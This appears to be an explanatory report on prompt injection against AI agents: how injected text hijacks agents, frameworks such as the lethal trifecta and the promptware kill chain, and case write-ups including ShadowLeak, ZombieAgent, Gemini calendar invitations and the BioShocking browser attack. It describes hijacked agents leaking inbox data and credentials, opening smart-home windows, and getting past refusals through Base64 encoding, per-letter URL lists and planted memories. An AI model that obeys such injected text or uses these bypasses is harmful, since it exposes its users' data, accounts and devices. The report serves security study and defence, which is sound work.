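# Damage from prompt injection in personal, enterprise and critical-infrastructure settings

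## What prompt injection is and what agents hold that can be harmed

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. An attack on a chatbot that can only write replies usually produces a strange or embarrassing one. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions, so an attack on an agent can cause it to send an email, copy a file, alter a line of code or make a payment.

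A Twitter user first used the name "prompt injection" in May 2022. It caught on after the programmer Willison (2022) proposed it independently on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an order to do something else. Willison modelled the name on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material that the model retrieves and the user is the victim.

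### How an agent works

A language model takes in text, called its context, and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. In an agent, an ordinary program assembles the context, starting with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), followed by descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model's output may be an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as an address and a message for a mail tool. The program runs the call, appends the result to the context and feeds the whole context back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

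The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also describes an agent as that loop. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) adds that agents keep state between turns and carry out plans of several steps, so a bad instruction can take effect well after the agent has read it. Many agents connect to tools and data through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so one agent may read text from a dozen services belonging to a dozen companies.

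### An injected email, from arrival to tool call

In a harmless hypothetical case, Ana has an AI assistant with access to her mail and calendar, and a stranger wants to put a joke in her calendar.

1. The stranger sends Ana an email about a conference. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, is a sentence asking any assistant that reads the message to add a calendar entry about buying bananas. The mail server delivers it like any other message, and Ana never opens it.
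2. The next morning Ana asks the assistant to summarise her new mail. The program places her request in the context, after the system prompt and the list of tools.
3. The model outputs a call to the mail-reading tool. The program runs it and appends eleven messages, the stranger's among them. The white lettering hides nothing here, because the model receives the characters without their colour.
4. The model predicts what comes next. A summary would fit Ana's request. A call to the calendar tool, with bananas in the title field, would fit the sentence in the email. If the model outputs the calendar call, the injection has worked.
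5. The program checks that the call is well formed and that Ana's account may create calendar entries. Both checks pass. The entry appears, and the model goes on to write the summary that Ana wanted.

The injected sentence, called the payload, reached the model through a channel that Ana had opened on purpose, without anyone guessing a password or exploiting a bug in the calendar. From step 4, the assistant was a hijacked agent, meaning that it carried out injected instructions with its own legitimate permissions. This was also a zero-click attack, because Ana did nothing with the malicious message except use her assistant as usual. If the assistant had a mail-sending tool instead of the calendar, the same five steps could end in exfiltration, which means moving data out to a place the attacker can read.

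### Why the model cannot reliably tell commands from data

NIST traces many of these weaknesses to the fact that models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Model makers try to mark the difference by tagging each part of the context as system prompt, user request or tool result, and by training the model to treat tool results as information rather than instructions.

The labels help less than one would hope. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers to infer from a model's internal activations which source the model assigns to a passage. The model attributed text that sounded like a user to the user, even when the text was tagged as a tool result. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) rose from 2% where this confusion was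 lowest to 70% where it was highest.

An operator can expect a current model to ignore most crude injections. In another test, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a file of secrets and a web page to summarise. Plain injections in the page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model except a small open one, which sent the file out in 26% of attempts. Other phrasings succeeded far more often, and an attacker can often try again with almost no effort, so an operator cannot count on a model to ignore the next attempt.

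SQL injection has a clean fix. The developer sends the database a fixed command with a slot for the data, and the database never runs what is in the slot. Willison hoped in 2022 for something similar in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has since published much the same judgement. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a model only predicts the next piece of text, that every defence has to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that lacks one, and that a complete fix may never come. Ye and colleagues' diagnosis leaves slightly more room for a fix, since different training might sharpen the distinction that training has blurred, but they too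 describe present defences as memorising known attacks.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into misusing its privileges by someone who lacks them. The program in step 5 checked whether Ana's assistant was allowed to write to the calendar, but it could not check who the instruction to do so came from.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

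Direct and indirect prompt injection differ in who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions to make the application do something its developer ruled out. Shortly after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers soon got it to repeat its own instructions. Indirect injection puts the attacker's instructions in content that the agent reads while working for an honest user. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that one poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it, so the attacker's effort does not grow with the number of victims. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this attack on agents "agent hijacking" and lists emails, websites and code repositories as places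 where an agent may encounter it.

Greshake and colleagues classified the delivery routes early on. An attacker can plant text where a model may retrieve it, such as on a web page or in a public code package. They found that instructions invisible to a human reader worked on the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. An attacker can also email the text to the target or trick people into pasting it into a chat. A short first payload can instruct the model to fetch a longer one, and an image can carry instructions too. Chu describes a newer route, in which malicious MCP servers hide instructions in the descriptions of the tools they offer.

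Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though the press and researchers often confuse the two terms; Willison (2024) complained of seeing the confusion constantly. A jailbreak bypasses a model's safety restrictions so that it produces what its maker trained it to refuse. By Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, injection requires an application that combines trusted and untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking targets the safety filters in the model itself. NIST's taxonomy makes a different distinction, classing a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the user. Brodt and colleagues treat the two as successive steps. Injection places the attacker's words in the context, and jailbreaking then overcomes a refusal if the attack requires it.

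An attacker often does not need to bypass the model's safety training. Agents routinely create calendar entries, forward documents and edit files, and Brodt and colleagues accept that injection alone may suffice when the model would ordinarily carry out the injected request. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons instructions does little to stop it from forwarding an invoice.

### What does not count

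Several kinds of AI security problems are not prompt injection. Criminals who use a language model to write malware or phishing emails are using AI as their own tool, and Chu also leaves such misuse to a separate literature. Agents can leak data, delete files or break out of a test environment without any injected text. In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, a submission to NIST from the AI company Perplexity, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to model errors, bad configuration and faulty tools. Ordinary breaches of AI companies, through stolen passwords or unpatched servers, are also excluded, as are conventional software flaws in agent products. For example, Li and colleagues cite a one-click attack in 2026 that let an intruder run code on a local agent without involving the language model. Incident reports often blur these distinctions, so some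 cases widely known as prompt injections are something else.

### What an agent holds

To do useful work, an agent needs access to valuable data that an attacker could steal or corrupt. Li and colleagues list login credentials for mail and financial services, card details, medical records and business secrets, spread across local files, cloud storage, email and workplace chat. The agent system also holds copies in tool results, working files and stored memories. Li and colleagues' company, Perplexity, sells agents to millions of users and thousands of enterprises, so it knows first-hand what data agents hold, but it also has a commercial interest in defending its products.

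Security engineers sort harm by three properties. Confidentiality fails when information reaches someone who should not have it. Integrity fails when somebody changes data, decisions or actions without authority. Availability fails when people cannot use a system or data they need. NIST uses nearly the same scheme for attacks on generative AI, with privacy in place of confidentiality and a fourth category for misuse.

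| What can be harmed | What it is | What a hijacked agent might do | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Passwords, keys and other values that grant access to whoever holds them | Send them to the attacker | Confidentiality |
| Tokens | Secrets that let a program act on an account, often without a further login | Send them out, or use them at once | Confidentiality, then integrity |
| Private files | Mail, documents, photographs, medical and financial records | Copy, alter or delete them | Confidentiality if copied, integrity if altered, availability if deleted |
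| Code | Source code and the scripts that build and run it | Insert a flaw, or copy private code out | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Workflow state | Records that tell a business process what has been approved, paid, shipped or deployed | Mark an unapproved request as approved, or stall the process | Integrity, availability |
| Money | Account balances, cards and purchasing authority | Pay the wrong party, or run up computing charges | Integrity; availability if the budget runs out |
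| Physical operation | Machines, buildings and medical devices under computer control | Issue a wrong command, or block a right one | Integrity, availability |

Harm in one row can lead to harm in another. A stolen access token starts as a loss of confidentiality, but the thief can then use it to act on the account from another machine, even after the agent has stopped, until somebody revokes it. Changes to code can spread harm further through the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes software and often holds powerful access tokens of its own. An injected change that passes through the pipeline reaches everyone who installs the product.

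Integrity losses can be harder to see than the exfiltration of a file, which may leave a trace in a network log. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys from one vendor although another offers the same quality for less. The payment is valid, the goods arrive, and nothing triggers an alert. Corrupted workflow state is similarly hard to see because each later step relies on a record that looks normal.

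The three properties fit physical operation least well. Industry uses operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes and devices such as pumps, valves and power equipment. A false command to a valve is by definition an integrity failure, but what matters is whether somebody gets hurt, which none of the three properties measures.

### Personal, enterprise and high-consequence settings

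The same hijack costs different people different things, depending on who owns the agent, what it can reach and who bears the loss.

A personal user runs an agent on her own accounts. A company supplies the agent, but she decides whether to connect it to her mail, calendar, private files, payment card, or a browser already logged in to her bank. An attack harms her first, though a bank may refund part of her loss. Her contacts may be harmed next. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an assistant able to read and send mail could spread injected instructions from one inbox to another, like a computer worm.

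In an enterprise, the employer owns the agent and the employer's administrators set its permissions. The agent may have access to shared drives, customer records, source code, internal chat and payment systems, so an email to one employee can expose data belonging to thousands of people. The company pays for investigation and repair, but customers also suffer some of the harm from leaked records or tampered software. When several agents work in a chain, an agent with few permissions can get one with more permissions to perform a sensitive operation. Li and colleagues note that responsibility is then hard to trace to any single component.

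High-consequence domains include water and power utilities, hospitals and other services whose failure can injure people. The operator owns the agent, which can reach operational technology (OT), clinical systems or the information staff use to make urgent decisions. Much of the loss falls on patients and households who never chose to use an agent and may not know one exists. The setting depends on what the agent can affect rather than which organisation runs it, so a hospital agent that drafts invoices is an enterprise case, while one that can change a medication order is a high-consequence case.

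A personal agent can also have access to data that belongs to someone else. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install themselves, connects a model to local files and to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Discord. When an employee installs it on a work laptop, it can reach the employer's files, and the employer may suffer a loss through permissions that its administrators never granted.

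## What decides how much damage a hijacked agent does

The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on the authority its owner gave it. If an attacker hijacks a calendar assistant every morning to add entries about bananas, its owner loses a few minutes deleting them. If the assistant could also make payments, the attacker could empty her bank account by changing the request in the same white text, which takes no more skill. Long before language models, computer security researchers called this misuse of a program's authority the confused deputy problem.

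### The confused deputy

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had given its compiler permission to write in the compiler's home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

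The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, though the user did not. Hardy explains that the compiler drew its authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to keep the two apart. He rejects checking for the billing file's name, which would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory, which would block legitimate requests. His remedy is a capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the company gives it one for the statistics file. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct the compiler to write to it.

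An agent also acts with one party's authority while reading text from another. Granting access through capabilities could limit what the agent can reach, but the model would still choose how to use the access it has, and a stranger's email can influence that choice. David C equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

That is the most damage a hijack can do, and many do much less. The attacker usually writes the payload in advance, without knowing which files exist or what the user will ask for, and may never see the result.

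### Theft needs a way out and sabotage does not

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three requirements for data theft: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry data to an attacker. If the owner removes any one of them, the theft fails. Even a tool that loads images from the web meets the third requirement, because the agent can write the stolen text into the image's address, and the attacker can then read it in the web server's log.

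Willison's sample payload asks an assistant to forward the user's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox. The forwarding needs all three conditions. The deletion needs only the attacker's text and a delete tool, so it would work even if the assistant had no outbound connection. Hardy's compiler likewise damaged the billing records without sending them anywhere. Sabotage does not always need private data either. An agent that sees nothing more confidential than a list of suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

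In a November 2025 post, which Glama (2025) reproduces, Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only exfiltration and that agents with tools face other, nastier risks. He welcomes a newer design rule, the Agents Rule of Two, because it also counts the ability to change state. *Beyond the lethal trifecta*, an article by the security vendor Blue41, describes the gap using the older scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It argues that the trifecta models confidentiality and that the other two properties need their own models.

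In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode to personal ChatGPT accounts. It restricts outbound network requests so that attackers have fewer ways to extract stolen data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, approves of the design and quotes OpenAI's caveat that an injection in a cached page or an uploaded file could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

The trifecta is also either present or absent, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that can leak one address book from one that can leak a hospital's archive.

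### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

How much of the possible damage an attacker causes depends on what happens after the payload arrives. Brodt and colleagues divide an attack into seven stages, which they call the promptware kill chain, after Lockheed Martin's model of ordinary network intrusions. Promptware is their word for input written to make a model misuse its application's permissions.

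The first stage, initial access, is the injection. The second, privilege escalation, is the jailbreak, used where the model would otherwise refuse. The name "privilege escalation" can mislead readers who know it from conventional computer security, because the agent gains no new permissions. A jailbreak brings the damage closer to the maximum those permissions allow, but doesn't raise that maximum.

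In the reconnaissance stage, the payload instructs the model to examine its own context and tools and choose the next step from what it finds. A poisoned web page can then work against an application the attacker knew nothing about. Only one of the 36 cases in the paper includes this stage. In many attacks, the attacker has already tailored the payload to a known product, so reconnaissance is unnecessary.

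Persistence lengthens the time over which an injection can do damage. A poisoned email or document can affect the agent again whenever the agent's search retrieves it, though retrieval is uncertain and newer material tends to push it down the rankings. Text planted in an agent's long-term memory enters every later conversation. Seventeen of the cases have some form of persistence.

Command and control lets the attacker change the agent's instructions after the initial injection. The planted text makes the agent fetch new instructions from a page the attacker edits, so an attacker who receives a list of files on Monday can ask for a particular one on Tuesday. This requires persistence and an agent that fetches untrusted content from the internet. In two cases, this worked through the model alone. In some others, the injection made the agent run ordinary malware, which then kept its own connection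 open, so switching off the agent would not end the attack.

Lateral movement increases the number of victims. A hijacked agent may trigger another agent, open other applications on the same device, or put copies of the payload in outgoing messages for other people's agents to read. Eleven cases include lateral movement. Brodt and colleagues say it raises the number of systems compromised per injection from one to many.

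In the last stage, actions on objective, the attacker does the harm by stealing data, sending fraudulent messages, making payments, causing physical effects or running their own code. The paper ranks code execution as the most severe because it can start a conventional intrusion with its own kill chain.

Brodt and colleagues list 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the rows of the list, 22 cases cross four or more stages, nine of them reach five, and none goes further. The paper's abstract says at least 21 cases cross that many stages, which is consistent with the list, but its introduction says 15, which matches the count for 2025 and January 2026 alone. The discrepancy remains in the version of 10 February 2026, the one listed on Schneier's website.

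The paper interprets the growth, from no such case in 2023 to seven in 2024 and 15 since, as a sign that attacks are maturing. That may be right, but most of the entries are demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish attacks that nobody has shown before. A longer chain also does not mean a bigger loss. In November 2024, somebody used a three-stage attack to persuade Freysa, an AI agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000.

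*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey that sorts injections by technique, leaves persistence, lateral movement, reconnaissance and command and control out of its scheme, treating them as parts of an attack's lifecycle. Those later stages mostly affect how much damage a hijack does, whereas better wording in the injection makes a hijack more likely.

### Whose losses count

Estimating that damage requires deciding whose losses to include. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) includes only those of the owner, the party that deploys the agent, grants it access to resources and is accountable for its actions. The agent causes owner-harm if the owner values the state of the world less after the agent acts than before, and at least one of the agent's actions helped to cause the change. Prompt injection produces what the paper calls indirect owner-harm, in which an adversary manipulates the agent into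 taking the harmful actions.

They chose this focus because most safety benchmarks test whether an agent will help a criminal hurt somebody else. Their eight categories are as follows.

| Category | What the agent does | Who else could lose (not in the paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Sends out keys, tokens or passwords | People whose accounts they open |
| Infrastructure exposure | Reveals or misconfigures networks and cloud systems | Customers whose records are stored there |
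| Privacy exposure | Sends personal or confidential business data to unauthorised parties | People whom the data describes |
| Inner circle leak | Reveals client lists, partner agreements or merger talks | Clients and partners |
| Asset destruction | Irreversibly deletes or corrupts data or settings | Anyone who relied on them |
| Exfiltration via tools | Uses authorised tools as covert channels for data | People whom the data describes |
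| Hijacking | Comes under an attacker's persistent control, with the owner's identity or access | People who trust messages from the owner |
| Unauthorised autonomy | Takes consequential actions without the required approval | The other party to the deal |

The paper acknowledges that its categories overlap. For example, a password forwarded by email is both a credential leak and exfiltration via tools. Some of its examples involve no attacker, such as the Samsung employees who pasted source code into ChatGPT. Theft of money has no category of its own. Zhang and Jiang put ten of the 27 injection tasks in AgentDojo, a public test set for agents, under "financial harm", which is not one of the eight categories.

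Under this definition, harm to third parties counts only when it also causes the owner a loss. If a clinic's agent leaks patient records, the clinic may face fines and lose patients, but the formula includes only the clinic's loss, not the patients'. If Ana's assistant sends a fraudulent link to everyone in her address book and deletes the sent copies, her friends may lose their savings while she loses little or nothing. If she loses nothing, the attack causes no harm under the definition. The definition is also hard to apply when an employee installs OpenClaw on a work laptop. Because the employee deployed the agent, the employer is a third party, even though its files are at risk.

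The definition has another gap because it compares the outcome with the state before the agent acted, rather than with the better outcome the agent might have achieved. When Li and colleagues' shopping agent overpays, for example, U still rises if the owner would rather have the goods than the money, so the overpayment does not count.

Zhang and Jiang are more convincing about context. Forwarding a contract to an outside address is harmless if the address belongs to the firm's lawyer but harmful if it belongs to a competitor. A filter cannot distinguish these cases from the content of the action alone. It also needs information about what belongs to the owner, whom the owner trusts with it and which actions the owner has approved.

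### How often hijacks happen: a worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. For attacks that nobody aims at a particular victim, the expected number of hijacks is a product of three terms:

expected hijacks = items read × share carrying a payload × success rate

Suppose a personal user's agent reads 200 emails, pages and documents a month, one item in 10,000 carries a payload, and 2% of payloads succeed. The user can expect 200 × 0.0001 × 0.02 = 0.0004 hijacks a month, or about one every 208 years. A firm with 5,000 such users can expect two a month, because its agents read a million items a month, about 100 of which carry a payload.

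A firm that averages two hijacks a month could go half a year without one and then have a dozen in one morning, because an attacker who finds wording that works may send it to the whole staff at once.

A targeted attacker changes the calculation, because the share of items carrying a payload no longer depends on luck. With 50 independent tries at 2% each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

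or about 64%. Here a personal user has no advantage over a firm. A journalist or the holder of a large cryptocurrency wallet might well attract 50 tries. Willison has this kind of attacker in mind when he calls 99% a failing grade in application security. Freysa gave up its money on attempt number 482.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is sensitive to the success rate per attempt. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance over 50 attempts falls to about 10%. Real rates vary widely with the model and the test. Willison relays a result Anthropic published in August 2026 from a test it had commissioned, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode.

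The weakest assumption is that each try is independent. If a model ignores one payload, it will probably ignore a near copy, so 50 similar tries are worth far fewer than 50 independent ones. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, since attackers will probably have to refine their attempts. If the operator had a 5% chance of noticing each failed try and shut the attacker out after noticing one, the chance of a successful hijack within 50 tries would drop from 64% to about 28%.

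### What one hijack costs

Expected loss is the expected number of hijacks multiplied by the average loss from each. The average loss can vary far more than the number of hijacks, and the agent's permissions limit how large it can get. An agent that can read only one folder can leak only that folder. An agent with a payment card can spend up to the card's limit, so raising the limit from $200 to $20,000 raises the maximum loss from the same injection a hundredfold. Willison suggests letting coding agents see only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs little.

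A short token lifetime limits the damage after an attacker steals a token from an agent, because the token stops working when it expires even if nobody has revoked it. If the owner takes 20 days to notice the theft, a one-hour token gives the thief at most an hour of access, while a 90-day token gives 20 days. Noticing the theft after two days instead of 20 would cut exposure by 18 days for the 90-day token and make no difference for the one-hour token. But a short lifetime does little to protect a small, valuable file, because a thief can copy it within an hour.

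A hijacked agent does more damage when it spreads the payload to other agents. If each hijacked agent successfully passes the payload to r others on average, and r is below 1, one hijack leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) hijacks in total, including the first. That is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9, so the invented firm's two hijacks a month would become four or 20. When r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the total depends on how many agents are within reach and how soon somebody intervenes. If a personal user has only one agent, most of the loss from spread may fall on other people.

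How long an attack goes undetected affects each of the other factors. A planted memory keeps working until somebody finds it, and a false approval in a business system may lead to a shipment, an invoice and a tax filing before anyone questions it. Attackers can also delay detection. Willison's sample payload deletes the password-reset emails, which are the messages most likely to alert the user.

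Reversibility is whether the owner can undo the harm, and how much effort or money that takes. Some harm, such as a death, cannot be undone at all. Ana can delete a calendar entry in seconds. She can restore a deleted document if she has a backup, and she can change a leaked password, but she cannot undo the exposure of her medical history once a stranger has read it. A developer can reverse a code change in their own repository much more easily than on the machines of customers who have installed it. A bank may recover a card payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually permanent.

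Damage also becomes harder to undo over time. If a firm keeps backups for 30 days, a corrupted record that it could easily restore on day 29 may be unrecoverable on day 31. The speed of detection therefore affects both how much damage builds up and how much of it the firm can undo.

Rare irreversible losses can dominate the average. In another invented case, 999 hijacks in 1,000 cost $50 each to fix and the remaining one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,050 per hijack, and 95% of it comes from the $1 million loss. The firm with two hijacks a month would spend about $1,200 on clean-up in a typical year and have a 2.4% chance each year of the $1 million loss. It could go ten years without that loss and still learn almost nothing from its own records about its real exposure. For an agent that can change a medication order, the chance of at least one successful hijack while it is in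 service is a more useful figure than the average monthly loss.

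## Demonstrations against personal assistants and AI browsers

When researchers hijack an agent in a live product, they prove that an attacker's text could cause the harm in that product at that time. This is stronger evidence than reasoning from the product's design, because the attack had to get past the live product's filters and confirmation boxes. But researchers normally attack their own accounts, plant the data they steal and publish the wording that finally worked. Their results give little idea of how often the attack would succeed against other people, and they don't show that anyone was harmed.

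Reports of demonstrations sometimes fail to distinguish them from actual harm. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026). Its summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, claims that data theft "had already occurred". Radware, the security company that discovered the vulnerability, mentions no victims in its own account, *ZombieAgent*.

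### ShadowLeak: inbox data in a web address

ZombieAgent builds on an earlier attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. Radware's *ShadowLeak* shows how a single email could make Deep Research send data from the inbox to an attacker.

The test inbox held a message from human resources with an employee's name and address in it. The attacker's email, about a restructuring package, asked any assistant reading it to find those details, add them to the end of a URL and open it. The email described the URL as a compliance lookup service, but the attacker ran the server behind it. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail about a new employee process, the agent read both messages and opened the URL, which sent the name and address to the attacker's server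 without the user seeing anything.

The researchers needed several attempts to make this work. Deep Research refused a plain request to send the data out, and it also refused when they presented the request as the user's own. Naming the browsing tool worked some of the time. Blaming failures on the network and asking the agent to retry helped, but the agent sometimes opened the address without the personal data. The attack worked when the researchers used the email to tell the agent to convert the data into Base64 first, supposedly for security, although anyone can reverse that encoding. According to Radware, the layer checking outgoing requests then received only a harmless-looking string.

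Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but does not say how many it ran. The rate is for the final wording of the injected prompt, tested against one version of the product with a user request that suited the attack. It excludes all the earlier failures, so an attacker starting from nothing would have had a much lower success rate at first.

In ShadowLeak, the request left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so only OpenAI could see the data leave. Earlier attacks had relied on the user's browser loading an image, which security software on the device or the office network had some chance of noticing. Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

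### ZombieAgent: the same theft, one letter at a time

OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as someone had supplied them. It could no longer add anything to the end of an address, which seemed to close the route that ShadowLeak had used.

Zvika Babo of Radware got around the rule by supplying every address in advance, so ChatGPT never had to alter one. His email listed an address for each letter and digit. To leak the name "Ana", ChatGPT would open the addresses for A, N and A in turn, and the attacker would read the name from the server's log. To keep the characters in order, Babo numbered the addresses by position, which takes 36 addresses per position, or 360 for a block of ten characters. The method needs one request per character, so it suits a name or a password much better than an archive of documents.

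Babo then made the attack last beyond one conversation. ChatGPT can store facts about a user in a memory that later chats read. OpenAI had already guarded against part of the danger. It had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat that had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail), and from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. But ChatGPT could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards, and a file that the user uploaded could still change memory.

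Babo's file planted two rules. Before answering any message, ChatGPT was to read an email with a particular subject line and carry out its instructions. It was also to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. The addresses stayed in the email, so the ban on addresses from memory did not apply to them. An attacker could presumably change the instructions later by sending another email with the same subject, which would give them the command and control stage of Brodt and colleagues' kill chain. This version required more of the victim than the email attack did, because the user had to upload the file once.

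In another test, Radware altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave misleading medical advice. The attack did not require a way to send data out, so it could harm a user who asks about a drug interaction even if the attacker learns nothing about them.

One variant of the attack could spread to other people. ChatGPT sent recent addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which emailed the same payload to each address. Radware demonstrated the technique but reported no measured rate of spread. A new recipient is at risk only if they have also connected their email to a vulnerable assistant and then use it.

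Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for software makers. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, so Radware's account is not the only evidence that it worked. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware gave no details of the fix, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. The news aggregator Particle News reports that ChatGPT can now open a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it. If that is right, OpenAI moved from restricting how ChatGPT builds an address to restricting where the address comes from, which would also stop attacks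 that use a prepared list of letters.

### Calendar invitations that opened a window

ChatGPT's connectors mostly expose information, but Google's Gemini assistants can also operate a phone and household devices. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, mainly by sending calendar invitations with instructions in the title. They ran every experiment on their own accounts, in their own homes.

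A main model in Gemini plans the work and passes jobs to smaller agents for the calendar, mail, the phone and the home. As protection, Google let only the main model start these agents and isolated each agent's context. But the agents still had to return their results to the main model. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, the calendar agent returned a list that included the title of the malicious invitation. That title contained instructions for the main model to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" and then use the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the meetings, the home agent opened the window.

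Other invitations turned on the boiler and the lights. On Android, Gemini could also launch other apps. One invitation started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, and another opened a website that recorded the phone's IP address, from which the researchers estimated its location. A pair of invitations leaked the titles of six meetings. The paper lists 14 scenarios, but not all of them are separate new attacks. It presents phishing and a self-spreading worm as attacks someone could build from the other demonstrations, and for disinformation it relies on an earlier blog post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

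An attack worked only if the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar, which depends on the calendar's settings, and the victim asked Gemini about meetings and then replied with one of the expected words. The window attack also needed a motorised window connected to Google Home. Brodt and colleagues note that even then, a calendar query does not always activate the payload.

Nassi and colleagues rate 73% of the threats as high to critical. Their own list puts ten of the 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. The published figure fits if the Zoom attack counts twice, once by calendar and once by email. The likelihood half of the rating matters more, since it is easy to misread. It averages six scores from 0 to 3:

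| Factor | Usual case in the study | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| User interaction | A frequent request, such as reading emails | 2 |

The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". None of the six factors measures how often Gemini obeyed the payload, so the rating shows that the attacks took little effort to attempt but is not a success rate. The much lower ratings after mitigation also call for caution, because the researchers estimated how hard their proposed defences would be to bypass without testing them.

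The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded by requiring users to confirm a wider range of sensitive actions, tightening its handling of suspicious links and adding a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google says its defences held when it reran the original attacks, with many variations, in internal tests. Its statement also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks.

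An open window is a minor hazard compared with a hijacked industrial machine or robot, but it could let a burglar in. A user at home can close it in seconds, but one who is away might not notice it for days.

### AI browsers that take a puzzle too seriously

An AI browser contains an agent that reads pages, clicks and types for the user. The agent works inside the user's logged-in sessions, so it can usually open whatever the user could open without re-entering a password.

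In June 2026 the security firm LayerX published an attack that had worked on all six products it tested: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. The user visited a malicious page and asked the agent to solve a puzzle there, which rewarded wrong answers such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once the agent had learned to give wrong answers, the next step was to open another page and copy the contents of a text box. That page redirected to the user's work code repository on GitHub, where the agent copied login credentials and passed them to the attacker. LayerX calls the technique BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is conditioned to obey.

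The puzzle acted as a jailbreak. LayerX's interpretation is that the agents stopped applying their safety rules because they treated the theft as a move in a game. The experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it, because LayerX doesn't describe a comparison in which the same page asked for the credentials without the puzzle. LayerX also doesn't give the number of attempts per product.

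The credentials were dummies in a plain text file, in a repository that LayerX had set up for the test. The headline of The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* therefore overstates the result, though the article explains that the file was harmless. The article adds that a real attack could target anything the agent could access in that session, including a password manager, but LayerX did not test an attack on one.

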